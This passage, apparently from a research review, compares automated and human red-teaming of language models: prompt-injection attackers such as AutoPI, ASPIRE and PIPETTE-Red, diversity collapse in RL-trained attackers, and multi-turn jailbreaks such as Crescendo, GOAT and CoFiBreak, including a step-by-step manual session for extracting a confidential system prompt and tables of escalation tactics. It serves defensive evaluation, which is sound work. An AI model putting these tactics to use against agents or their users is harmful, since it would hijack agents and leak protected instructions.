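AutoPI uses PIAtlas to write its attacks, and its developers use the same catalogue to count the techniques that worked. A high count might therefore show only that AutoPI follows the catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis took several steps to check for this.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack text three times without being shown which program had written it or which technique was intended. A label counted if at least two of the three calls agreed. Of 132 successful sweep attacks, 73% received the label of the intended sub-technique.

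They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. On this comparison, the sweep's lead over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5.

The researchers also measured variety without using the catalogue. They masked the attacker's goal in each text, converted the texts into vectors with two different models, and calculated the average distance between the vectors. AutoPI's sweep was slightly more varied than PIMiner's attacks with one model (0.47 against 0.45) and less varied with the other. But about a quarter of the sweep's successes are copies of the standard template, which AutoPI always tries first. In scenarios that the template didn't break, AutoPI's attacks were more varied than PIMiner's with both models. AutoPI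 therefore does seem to cover a wider range of attacks, though by less than the counts of 31 and 22 suggest.

The count can also mislead because it includes any technique that succeeds even once in the benchmark. All 31 techniques might work somewhere while most individual scenarios are vulnerable to only a few. A technique also counts if it appears in a successful text that would have worked without it, which favours attackers that combine techniques. Sweep attacks average about two sub-technique labels, compared with five or six for attacks by the rival programs. A tester could find out which techniques matter by removing them one at a time and rerunning the attack.

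### Cost per attempt and a more robust target

Damianakis and Psounis estimate that AutoPI uses 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, including training, compared with at least 4.7 for CtH and about 14.5 for PIMiner. However, most testers care about the compute needed to find a vulnerability. CtH broke almost twice as many scenarios as the sweep with the same total compute, so it used about half as much per broken scenario.

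CtH's cost may be higher. Damianakis and Psounis measured one of its three training stages and estimated 78 GPU-hours for all three. CtH's developers trained the released version against paid commercial models and didn't report what that cost. But a team that downloads the trained attacker doesn't have to pay for the training.

The researchers also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The standard template succeeded in four, CtH and PIMiner in five each, and the two AutoPI strategies in six each. The paper describes AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but these percentages reflect differences of only one or two scenarios. The 20% comes from six successes against five, and the 50% from six against four on the 57 scenarios that another attacker, AutoDojo, could run.

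After thousands of runs, CtH, PIMiner and AutoPI had each broken only one or two more scenarios than a single attempt with the template, and AutoDojo had broken no more than the template on the scenarios it could run. This is good evidence that Haiku 5.5 resists these attackers, but they all used fairly small open models to write their attacks, and a stronger model might break more scenarios. AutoPI's two strategies broke the same number of scenarios, so the result provides no evidence of a trade-off between success and coverage on robust models.

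### ASPIRE searches for scenarios as well as wordings

AutoPI varies the text within a given scenario. ASPIRE, released in October 2026, also chooses the scenario. Its developers, He and colleagues, count each successful combination of harmful consequence, injection method and environment as one vulnerability. For the office assistant, forwarding confidential mail because of a fake tool result in a supplier's message would be one vulnerability, and forwarding it because of a fake tool result in a meeting invitation would be another.

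ASPIRE uses two components to propose tests. The "explore" component looks for consequences and environments that earlier tests haven't covered. The "exploit" component repairs tests that partly worked and checks whether confirmed attacks also work in other environments or with other methods. He and colleagues ran each component alone and then both together against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
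|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit-only search had a higher success rate than explore-only search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. A team comparing only success rates would therefore choose the method that gave its developers far less to fix. Running both components gave the best result on both measures, though this may be partly because more tests were run, since each component can propose up to eight per round.

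Which defence works best also depends on whether it is judged by the attack's success rate or by the number of vulnerabilities. PI-Guard, a classifier that detects injections, reduced ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0% and the number of vulnerabilities from 96 to 84. MELON, which looks for actions that the agent would take even without the user's request, reduced the success rate only to 51.0% but reduced the number of vulnerabilities to 78.

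ASPIRE's success rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's, because ASPIRE's are shares of tests and AutoPI's are shares of scenarios broken at least once. ASPIRE also chooses which harm to cause and writes the user's harmless request. Three other attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests against the same model, but the two published ones had to work with fixed user tasks. He and colleagues take the gap as evidence that refining attack texts is no longer enough against current agents. That may be right, but some of the gap could be because ASPIRE can avoid difficult tasks and the two published attackers can't.

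"Coverage" also means different things for ASPIRE and AutoPI. ASPIRE's 96 vulnerabilities involved only six broad injection methods, so most of the variety came from the consequences and environments. AutoPI measures variety in technique and leaves the scenarios unchanged. A team that needs both kinds could use ASPIRE to propose scenarios for the office assistant and AutoPI to find different wordings for each. The first step is unlikely to be too expensive, since each vulnerability ASPIRE found cost between $0.23 and $2.00.

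### Why attackers collapse onto a few techniques

The scoring formula for reinforcement learning helps explain why trained attackers become repetitive. Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks, of which eight use fake tool results and eight claim authority. Six of the fake tool results succeed, but only two of the authority claims do. Half of all the attacks succeed, so each success scores +1 and each failure −1. The fake tool results total +4 and the authority claims −4. Training therefore makes authority claims rarer, and after enough rounds the attacker may hardly try them, even though they work a quarter of the time and may work in scenarios where fake tool results fail.

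CtH converged on a different strategy. More than 99% of its successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B claimed authority, and 95% argued that the model had an obligation to comply. Rewarding the attacker for varied wording doesn't reliably prevent this convergence. He, Wang and colleagues report that RL-Hammer's attacker earned such rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy.

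Attackers that don't use reinforcement learning can also become repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis report that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples in its library, even though PIMiner is designed to record new methods. This may be because a strategy with many recorded successes looks relevant to more scenarios, so PIMiner uses it more and records further successes. AutoPI's revisions also stayed close to the starting template, with 99% of its successful attacks keeping at least one of the template's techniques.

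OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against defending models that were learning to resist it. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though a defender eventually learns to resist a repeated attack, which should in principle push the attacker to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders with different strengths helped, since no single strategy worked well on all of them.

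To show that GPT-Red's attacks vary, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had evidently adapted to individual models. But this doesn't show how many techniques it used, because two models can respond differently to slightly different wordings of the same technique. Wallace and colleagues also judged the attacks' diversity by reading them, which makes it hard to compare GPT-Red with AutoPI or CtH.

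In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Microsoft researcher Tava (2026) tracked how an attacker model's attacks lost variety during training. Tava trained one open model to jailbreak another while the second learned to refuse, and ran the experiment three times. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava converted the attacks into vectors and compared the average distance between attacks on the same request with the distance before training.

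By the final check, the three attackers had kept only 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. Before training, the first attack worked on at most one of the 26 requests, but by the end it worked on 58%, 77% or 85% of them, depending on the run.

In two runs, the attackers' variety rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its original level before falling. After four rounds, one attacker's first attacks succeeded on 42% of requests, while its variety was still slightly above the starting level. A team that wants varied attacks might therefore do better to save attacks throughout training than to use only the final attacker.

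Tava also gives reasons for caution. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to score as more similar on this kind of measurement. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the remaining variety to between 68% and 72%. The decision to stop training came after the measurements had fallen below the study's threshold, which could make the final figures look worse than they would after a planned stop. The study also didn't include an attacker trained against an unchanging defender, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the loss of variety.

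Distance between texts also doesn't measure the number of techniques. Two runs had almost the same measured loss of variety. In one, 79% of the successful attacks at the end presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while in the other, four families of attack each made up between 17% and 32% of the successes.

### Retraining a model on the attacks

Repetitive attacks are a particular concern when developers train a model on them to make it more robust. He, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often also provides better training material. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from the AgentDyn benchmark. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

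The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each set, then attacked each copy on 40 pairs from AgentDojo. They used one fixed attack and two adaptive searches, none of them used in training, and reported the highest of the three success rates. The attacks hijacked the model in up to 19 of the 40 pairs after reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger set, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's smaller set.

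They repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler training method in which the model learns to copy its own correct actions from runs without an attack. They also built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which rewards new strategies.

| Model and training method | Pairs hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
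| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two pairs. Even the third difference, 19 against 11, could be chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about 11% of the time if the two copies were equally vulnerable and the pairs were independent samples. The more resistant copy was also slightly worse at ordinary work, completing 53 of 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for the other, so some of its resistance may have come from doing less. The results show that training on more successful attacks doesn't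 guarantee a more robust model, but they are weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material.

The case for variety rests more on PIPETTE-Red. It keeps a record of the strategies that have already worked and has a language model grade how fully they explain each new attack. The grade *E* runs from 0 to 1, and each attack earns an extra reward of

*r* = *s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A familiar strategy in new words has an *E* close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A new strategy earns more, but only if it works, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

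Models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks were hijacked least often in all four comparisons. PIPETTE-Red also broke 71% of the training pairs for Qwen3-4B and supplied 8,299 attacks, more than PISmith on both counts, so success and variety can increase together. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the larger number of attacks may also have helped and the three attackers sampled their attacks differently. The adaptive searches in the final test used an attacking model with only four billion parameters, and a stronger one might have broken more pairs.

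OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks on a much larger scale to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the injection competition, the attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is limited evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. Tests that withheld particular attacks, datasets or a whole type of task from training are more convincing, and in these GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. But GPT-Red wrote these attacks too, so the results don't show how well the training protects against a system that attacks differently.

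### Maximising success or maximising coverage

A team deciding whether to release a product has good reason to use the attacker with the highest success rate. One working technique is enough to divert a payment, so the team mainly needs to know whether anyone can break scenario 5 at all. In the AgentDojo comparison, CtH broke at least 41% of all scenarios that AutoPI's sweep had failed to break. A report based on the sweep alone would have listed those scenarios as unbroken, even though the sweep covered more techniques than any other attacker.

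Coverage becomes more useful once the team starts to fix the product. Nearly all of CtH's successful attacks claimed authority, so developers who relied on CtH might train the assistant to ignore such claims, see CtH's success rate fall and conclude that the assistant was robust. They would have no reason to fix two other weaknesses that AutoPI's sweep found. Its attacks also succeeded with an instruction in French and with a request for a fictional script, techniques that didn't appear in any successful attack by CtH, PIMiner or AutoDojo. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its own automated attacker for new manipulation techniques and not for new wordings.

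A team that tried only to raise its technique count could waste effort, because a technique that works once counts as much as one that works in hundreds of scenarios. Reporting how many scenarios each technique broke would be more informative. The team could also use the most successful attacker to find vulnerable scenarios, fix the weaknesses, and then run the attacker again without the techniques it used most. If the scenarios still break, the team has found weaknesses that repeating the original test might have missed.

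Teams also may not always have to choose between success and coverage. The main evidence for a trade-off comes from one open model on one benchmark, and limitations in AutoPI's sweep could explain its lower success rate. The sweep is designed to use one sub-technique per attack, although attackers often combine several, and it uses feedback from failures but not from successes. ASPIRE and PIPETTE-Red did well on both measures, though each used its own definition of coverage.

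The effect on training is even less certain. The PIPETTE comparisons used models with four and eight billion parameters, and Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks. To test whether wider coverage makes a model safer, researchers could train one copy of a model on AutoPI's attacks and another on the same number of CtH's, then test both against a third attacker. Developers have good reason to include varied attacks in training, but they won't have a reliable estimate of how much protection the variety adds until someone runs this test on several larger models.

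## Multi-turn probing by human testers and by programs

Most of the attackers in these experiments write one text, see what the target does with it and start again. An employee who wants the office assistant to write a threat can also reply to its refusal. Multi-turn probing tests how the assistant responds as the conversation continues. People do it by hand, and programs can now hold the whole conversation too.

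### What a conversation adds

A chat model takes in the whole conversation before each reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as

*r<sub>t</sub>* = *M*(*q<sub>t</sub>* | *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *q<sub>t</sub>* is the user's message at turn *t*, *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is everything both sides wrote before it, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reply of the model *M*. The same message can therefore get a refusal at the start of one conversation and an answer at the end of another.

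The conversation history helps an attacker in two ways. First, the attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless, and a defence that checks each message separately for harmful intent may miss it. Second, the model's earlier answers influence how it responds to each new request. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, used this second effect to build an attack called Crescendo. They argue that language models tend to continue patterns and pay attention to recent text, especially their own. They compare the effect to the foot-in-the-door tactic in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

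The tester also learns from each refusal. If the assistant objects to naming a colleague but not to an angry tone, the tester knows which part to change. Restarting the conversation clears the accumulated context, but the tester keeps this knowledge. A battery needs long conversations if attacks succeed mainly because of the context, but well-informed single messages might be enough if they succeed mainly because of what the tester has learned.

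Two comparisons seem to favour long conversations over single messages, but neither is conclusive. *MultiBreak* compares its conversations with single-turn attacks that a program wrote for the same harmful requests. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, extending the attack to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. However, the benchmark groups conversations by how many turns they needed to succeed, which suggests that each had already worked on some model.

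*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. But each extra turn also gives the attacker another try. Five independent messages with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65<sup>5</sup>), or somewhat less often if some requests are much harder than others. Unless the single-turn attacker also had five tries, the improvement could come largely from repetition.

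### Why nobody can test every conversation

If a tester has five sensible options at each of six turns, there are 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 paths through a single scenario. At ten minutes per conversation, one person would need about 2,600 hours to try them all. If the target can also refuse, partly comply or comply after each of the first five turns, the number of paths rises to about 3.8 million. These figures are too low, since a tester can write far more than five different messages at each turn.

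A team that adds "multi-turn" to its test matrix as a delivery method tests only one of thousands of possible conversation paths in each cell, and a failure on that path is little evidence about the others.

A tester can shorten the search by trying five openings, keeping the one that gets the most promising reply, trying five continuations of that, and so on. This takes only 30 messages, but the most promising opening may fail, while one that got a less promising reply might have worked by the fifth turn. Human testers and programs both have to decide which branches to drop, and they can miss a weakness if they choose poorly.

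A fixed suite stores whole conversations, so the tester doesn't have to decide what to send next, but its later messages respond to a different model's replies. Russinovich and colleagues say multi-turn datasets are hard to build because later messages depend on the model's earlier replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) notes that all the multi-turn benchmarks published by then were static.

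### A manual session

Manual sessions work best for the four office assistant scenarios that start with the employee's own message, because the attacker sees every reply. A tester might, for example, try scenario 10, in which the assistant reveals its confidential system prompt.

1. **Write down the aim.** The developers put an invented phrase in the prompt, and the attack succeeds if the phrase appears in a reply.
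2. **Choose a starting hypothesis.** For example, the assistant may refuse to quote its rules but agree to explain its decisions, and several explanations together may reveal the wording. The hypothesis helps the tester recognise progress.
3. **Set a limit.** Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, allowed each tester 30 minutes per harmful request. Russinovich and colleagues limited attempts instead, to four per task.
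4. **Take notes on each turn.** These should include the message, the full reply, the settings and what the tester inferred. Li and colleagues' testers also recorded their main tactic, the time they took and other ideas they had tried. Without such comments, a reader sees only the path that worked.
5. **Decide what to do after each reply.** The tester continues if the reply is a step towards the aim, and rewords the message if only the wording seems to have failed. If the whole direction looks wrong, the tester returns to an earlier turn and branches. If the conversation is full of refusals, it is usually better to restart, since the model may stay consistent with them.
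6. **Rerun a success.** The tester sends the same messages again several times, and a colleague then tries the same idea in a live conversation.

The two reruns in step 6 can give very different results. If an attack depends on four intermediate replies, and the model gives the needed reply 80% of the time at each step, replaying the messages will work at most 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). A live tester could adjust to an unexpected reply and still succeed. A low success rate on replay therefore doesn't show that the weakness is hard to exploit, though it does make the conversation less useful as a regression test.

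The time limit also affects the result. Successful attacks in Li and colleagues' study took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. These averages exclude testers who ran out of time, so they can't show that the 30-minute limit was long enough.

A report on manual sessions should also describe the testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier manual exercises by how expert the testers were, how many took part, and whether they worked alone or in teams. When a tester finds no successful attack in half an hour, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the tester was a crowdworker or a specialist.

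### What changes between turns

Testers' tactics differ in what they change from one message to the next.

| What changes | How the conversation develops | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | Moves from a general topic to a specific one | From workplace disputes in general to one colleague (scenario 11) |
| Size of the request | Asks for slightly more than the target last granted | A complaint becomes harsher with each draft (scenario 11) |
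| Number of pieces | Collects parts that look harmless, then combines them | The parts of a fraudulent mailing, requested separately (scenario 12) |
| Situation | Establishes a role, story or emergency before making the request | An invented audit of the assistant's rules (scenario 10) |
| Form of the answer | Keeps the content but asks for another format or style | The rules as a table instead of a quotation (scenario 10) |
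| Response to a refusal | Removes the detail that caused the objection, or questions the objection | A payment request with a new justification (scenario 9) |

Many of these tactics can also work within one message. Li and colleagues sort their testers' attacks into seven tactics, only one of which requires several turns. In that tactic, the tester sends a series of harmless-looking messages that add up to a harmful request. That tactic worked against all four defences in their study, as did disguising the request and, more surprisingly, directly asking for what the tester wanted.

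### The 2024 study of human testers

Li and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, published their study in August 2024. Experienced testers used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack four defences, all applied to the small open model Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each request, and up to two reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. The researchers compared the results with those of six automated single-turn attacks.

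| Defence | How it works | Human testers | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Alters the model's internal activity | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | Trains the model against disturbances of its internal activity | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | Alters the model's internal activity | 70.4% | 0% |

The CYGNET figure for automated attacks comes from its developers' own tests, so it isn't directly comparable. The study is best known for finding that human testers had success rates above 70% against defences with reported rates in single digits. The results in the table vary more than this suggests, since human testers reached only 52% against RR, and the automated attacks together succeeded on 68% of requests against DERTA.

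The researchers released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. They removed the models' replies for safety reasons, so readers can't see what the testers were reacting to.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison of people and programs. The testers had several turns, could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit and could choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies. Two of the automated attacks had access to the model's internal weights, which the testers did not, but none could use more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo because its developers hadn't yet released the code. The results show that the defences of 2024 had a serious gap, but not whether a program could also have found it.

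### People or turns?

Li and colleagues tested people with several turns and programs with one, so their results can't separate the effect of using human testers from the effect of allowing more turns. Separating them would require testing both people and programs with one message and with several. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench, 91.6% took more than one turn, but this doesn't show how well people would do with a single message, because testers who know they can send another have no reason to perfect the first.

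A later experiment suggests that multiple turns explain much of the gap. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used PyRIT's automated version of Crescendo against circuit breakers, a defence of the same kind as RR. The program could take up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. It succeeded in 54.2% of attacks, while single-turn attacks in an earlier study of the defence averaged 3.8%. People achieved a similar rate, 51.7%, against RR. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the requests and judges differed and the researchers found that the program's judge didn't always apply their definition of success. Even so, a program that can hold a conversation clearly did far better than the programs in Li and colleagues' comparison.

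In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the messages in each of the 537 released conversations into a single prompt. They kept the human wording and formatted the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short program. They sent both the original conversations and the combined prompts to four models.

| Model | Original conversation | Range for the three single-message formats | Best of the three formats |
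|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

In the last column, which Ha and colleagues emphasise, single messages win by up to 17.5 percentage points, but the single-message attack gets three tries and the conversation gets one. Taken separately, the single-message formats beat the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in the other six, so combining the messages into one made little overall difference.

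This suggests that the turns matter more for finding an attack than for delivering it. The human testers' later messages already reflect what they learned from the targets' replies. Once somebody has found a conversation that works, a team can often test the same idea in one message, which uses 60% fewer tokens on average.

The experiment probably underestimates how well live conversations work, though, because the original conversations were also replayed, so nobody could adjust them to the new models. Some tactics, such as telling the model to continue after it has refused, also seemed to need multiple turns. The threshold for success was low, and if only answers with the maximum harm score count, the original conversations succeeded between 14% and 39% of the time.

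None of these studies restricted human testers to one message, so the effect of using a person rather than a program is still uncertain. The evidence that allowing a conversation makes a difference is much stronger, although part of that difference comes from having more tries.

### Crescendo and GOAT

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first ran the Crescendo attack by hand. They started with a harmless question related to the goal, then referred to the model's own replies in each following request, so their messages contained little that a filter could recognise as harmful. They tried ten tasks on each of seven models and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though in two of these an output filter then blocked the answer. The testers had invented the attack, so other people might have done less well.

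One automated version of multi-turn probing gives a language model the goal and the conversation so far. The model writes the next question, and other model calls check whether the target refused and how close its answer came to the goal. After a refusal, the program removes the failed exchange from the target's context, and the attacking model uses the refusal to write a different question.

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) presents a system from Meta that gives an attacking model descriptions of seven techniques, such as role play and mixing the harmful request with harmless ones. The model may combine them. Before each message, it describes the target's last reply, considers its progress towards the goal and chooses a strategy. Given ten conversations of up to five turns for each of 100 harmful requests, GOAT succeeded on 97% of the requests against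 Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. The later conference version (Pavlova, 2025) reports 94% for GPT-4o.

These high rates were measured on older models, and they depend on the rules of the test. Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack with its original settings, up to 50 messages, and its own judge. They then required three judges to agree. Finally, they kept that requirement but limited each attack to ten messages with no restarts. These are the success rates against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

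| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Original settings, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door drops from second place to last. Most of the apparent success of the two leading attacks came from lenient judges. The low figures in the last column don't show that GPT-5 is safe against multi-turn attacks, because a real attacker may send more than ten messages.

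Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. Replacing Crescendo's message-writing part reduced its success most, while the rules for retrying and restarting mattered less. An attack that combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's methods of revising messages and deciding when to restart beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

### RedTWIZ and the branching problem

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest where some teams made coding assistants safer while others tried to get malicious code or advice from them. The system combines several attack methods, which use five-turn conversations.

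One method stores past conversations as a tree that alternates between the attacker's tactics and the target's reactions. It reduces each reply to a few labels, such as whether the target refused and whether it wrote code, so different replies can share a branch. The program records how often each branch succeeded and cuts those that rarely did. In a contest, it follows the branch with the best record. The labeling and cutting keep the tree manageable, but the labels omit details that a human tester might use, such as the reason for a refusal.

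A separate planner decides which attack method to use next. It gives each method *i* a score of

*μ<sub>i</sub>* + *c*√(ln *n* / *n<sub>i</sub>*),

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the method's success rate so far, *n<sub>i</sub>* is how often the planner has tried it, *n* is the total number of tries and *c* controls how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 2, one method has succeeded in six of ten tries and another has failed in both of its two. Their scores are about 1.6 and 2.2, so the planner tries the second method again, because two failures are weak evidence that it doesn't work.

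In tests with 200 exploratory attacks followed by 200 more, this planner succeeded 65.5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 29% for using every method equally. Against Llama 3.1 8B, where most methods worked anyway, the planner raised the rate only from 78% to 84%. Another planner did slightly better against Claude, but Horal and colleagues preferred this one because it kept trying a wider range of methods.

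RedTWIZ's success rate was 27.8% in the first tournament, 34.9% in the second and 12.3% in the third. Horal and colleagues attribute the final drop to stronger defenders. Surprisingly, one of the methods that the planner chose most often in the second tournament wrote all five messages in advance, while the planner hardly used the tree. The prewritten messages imitated harmless requests that the organisers had given the defending teams, so their advantage might not carry over to another product.

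### CoFiBreak and varied strategies

In *CoFiBreak*, released in October 2026, Song, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker that also writes the whole conversation before sending the first message. They used reinforcement learning, with Llama 3.1 8B as both attacker and target, and aimed to prevent the loss of variety that affects other trained attackers.

The training adds two rewards for variety, which an attack can earn only if its success score is above a threshold. For the first, a language model labels the strategies used in each turn. If *p<sub>i,k</sub>* is strategy *k*'s share of conversation *i*, and *p̄<sub>k</sub>* is its average share across the successful conversations in the group, the reward is

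−Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>i,k</sub>* ln *p̄<sub>k</sub>* − 0.3*H<sub>i</sub>*,

where *H<sub>i</sub>* is larger for conversations that mix many strategies. Suppose the group uses one strategy 80% of the time and another 20%. A conversation that uses only the common strategy earns 0.2, and one that uses only the rare strategy earns 1.6.

The second reward discourages reuse of the same story or format within a strategy. It compares the texts as numerical vectors after removing the information about the harmful request, because two attacks on the same subject look similar even when their strategies differ. In one measurement, such pairs had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for pairs with the same strategy and different subjects.

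In a test with 30 requests, setting the success threshold to zero raised the variety score from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered the share of requests broken on the first try from 67% to 41%.

Song and colleagues then attacked newer models that CoFiBreak hadn't trained against, and reran several older attackers for comparison. The table gives the share of 159 HarmBench requests that each attacker got the model to comply with within ten conversations.

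| Attacker | Reacts to the target's replies | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Yes | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| X-Teaming | Yes | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| SEMA | No | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 40.9% | 18.2% |
| CoFiBreak | No | 52.8% | 35.2% |

CoFiBreak also broke 89.9% of the requests against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only one conversation per request, it broke just four more requests than Crescendo on Claude Opus 4.6 (21 against 17). Song and colleagues report a higher rate for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.0%, on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. But CoFiBreak was trained on 80% of AdvBench, and the test seems to include those requests, so HarmBench is the fairer measure. Anthropic and Google have since released newer versions of both models.

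Across equal numbers of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA, an earlier trained attacker. This count relied on a catalogue of 397 strategies that played no part in CoFiBreak's training. The variety was useful because the most effective strategies differed between models. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings, while Claude Opus 4.6 was most vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions.

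CoFiBreak beat Crescendo and X-Teaming without adjusting its messages to the conversation, which also casts doubt on the idea that a multi-turn attacker has to read the replies. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the other two did well because they make such adjustments. However, CoFiBreak had learned from a great many replies during training, and what it learned evidently carried over to other models. An attacker that had the same training and could also react to replies might do better still.

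The rerun scores for older attackers may also be too low. In Song and colleagues' test, GOAT succeeded on 55.2% of AdvBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers had reported 97% against the same model, but they used different requests, a different judge and an attacking model trained to be helpful regardless of harm. GOAT and Crescendo depend on the model that writes their messages, so a better one could change the ranking.

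### What is left for human testers

Pavlova and colleagues proposed that programs should test known risks at scale while people explore new ones. But in 2025, people were still doing much of both kinds of testing. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that 11 of 15 professional testers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones. The interviews didn't measure how well those tools worked.

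Human testers are most useful where a test needs judgement about harm. Crescendo, GOAT and CoFiBreak all start with a goal that a person wrote, and their scores depend on a judge. One of RedTWIZ's judges missed a third of the malicious explanations it was meant to detect. Such errors also misdirect an adaptive attacker, so people need to check some intermediate replies as well as the final results.

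Human testers don't necessarily choose goals well, though. Few of the testers interviewed for *Organization Matters* used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for, and their answers were vague when they were asked whom they were protecting. ASPIRE, which derives harmful outcomes from a product's tools, may already cover some harms that such testers would overlook.

Inventing new tactics is another traditional strength of human testers, but the evidence on it is mixed. CoFiBreak's first variety reward uses a fixed list of strategies, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this list can't take in new ones as they emerge. But Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the attacker in *SEMA* without existing strategies or outside data. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeating Crescendo's single strategy with more randomness eventually worked about as well as giving X-Teaming a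 new strategy for each run. A long list of human tactics may therefore add less than it seems to, at least in tests where any sufficiently harmful text counts as a success.

Specialist knowledge is harder to replace, and general testers may lack it too. Li and colleagues also had their testers attack a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. In 240 hours of work on 43 questions, the testers succeeded on about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. They did less well than on HarmBench, and the researchers suspected that the testers needed training in biology. For a product such as the office assistant, the equivalent specialist is someone who knows how the company approves payments and which customer messages would be damaging.

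These programs have mainly been shown to elicit harmful text. An attack on scenario 9 succeeds only if it produces a payment above the limit, which a program can confirm from the payment log without a fallible judge. That could make automated conversations more reliable for this scenario, but only testing people and programs on the same scenarios can show whether people would still find attacks that the programs miss.

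## Fixed, automated and human attacks compared on the same targets

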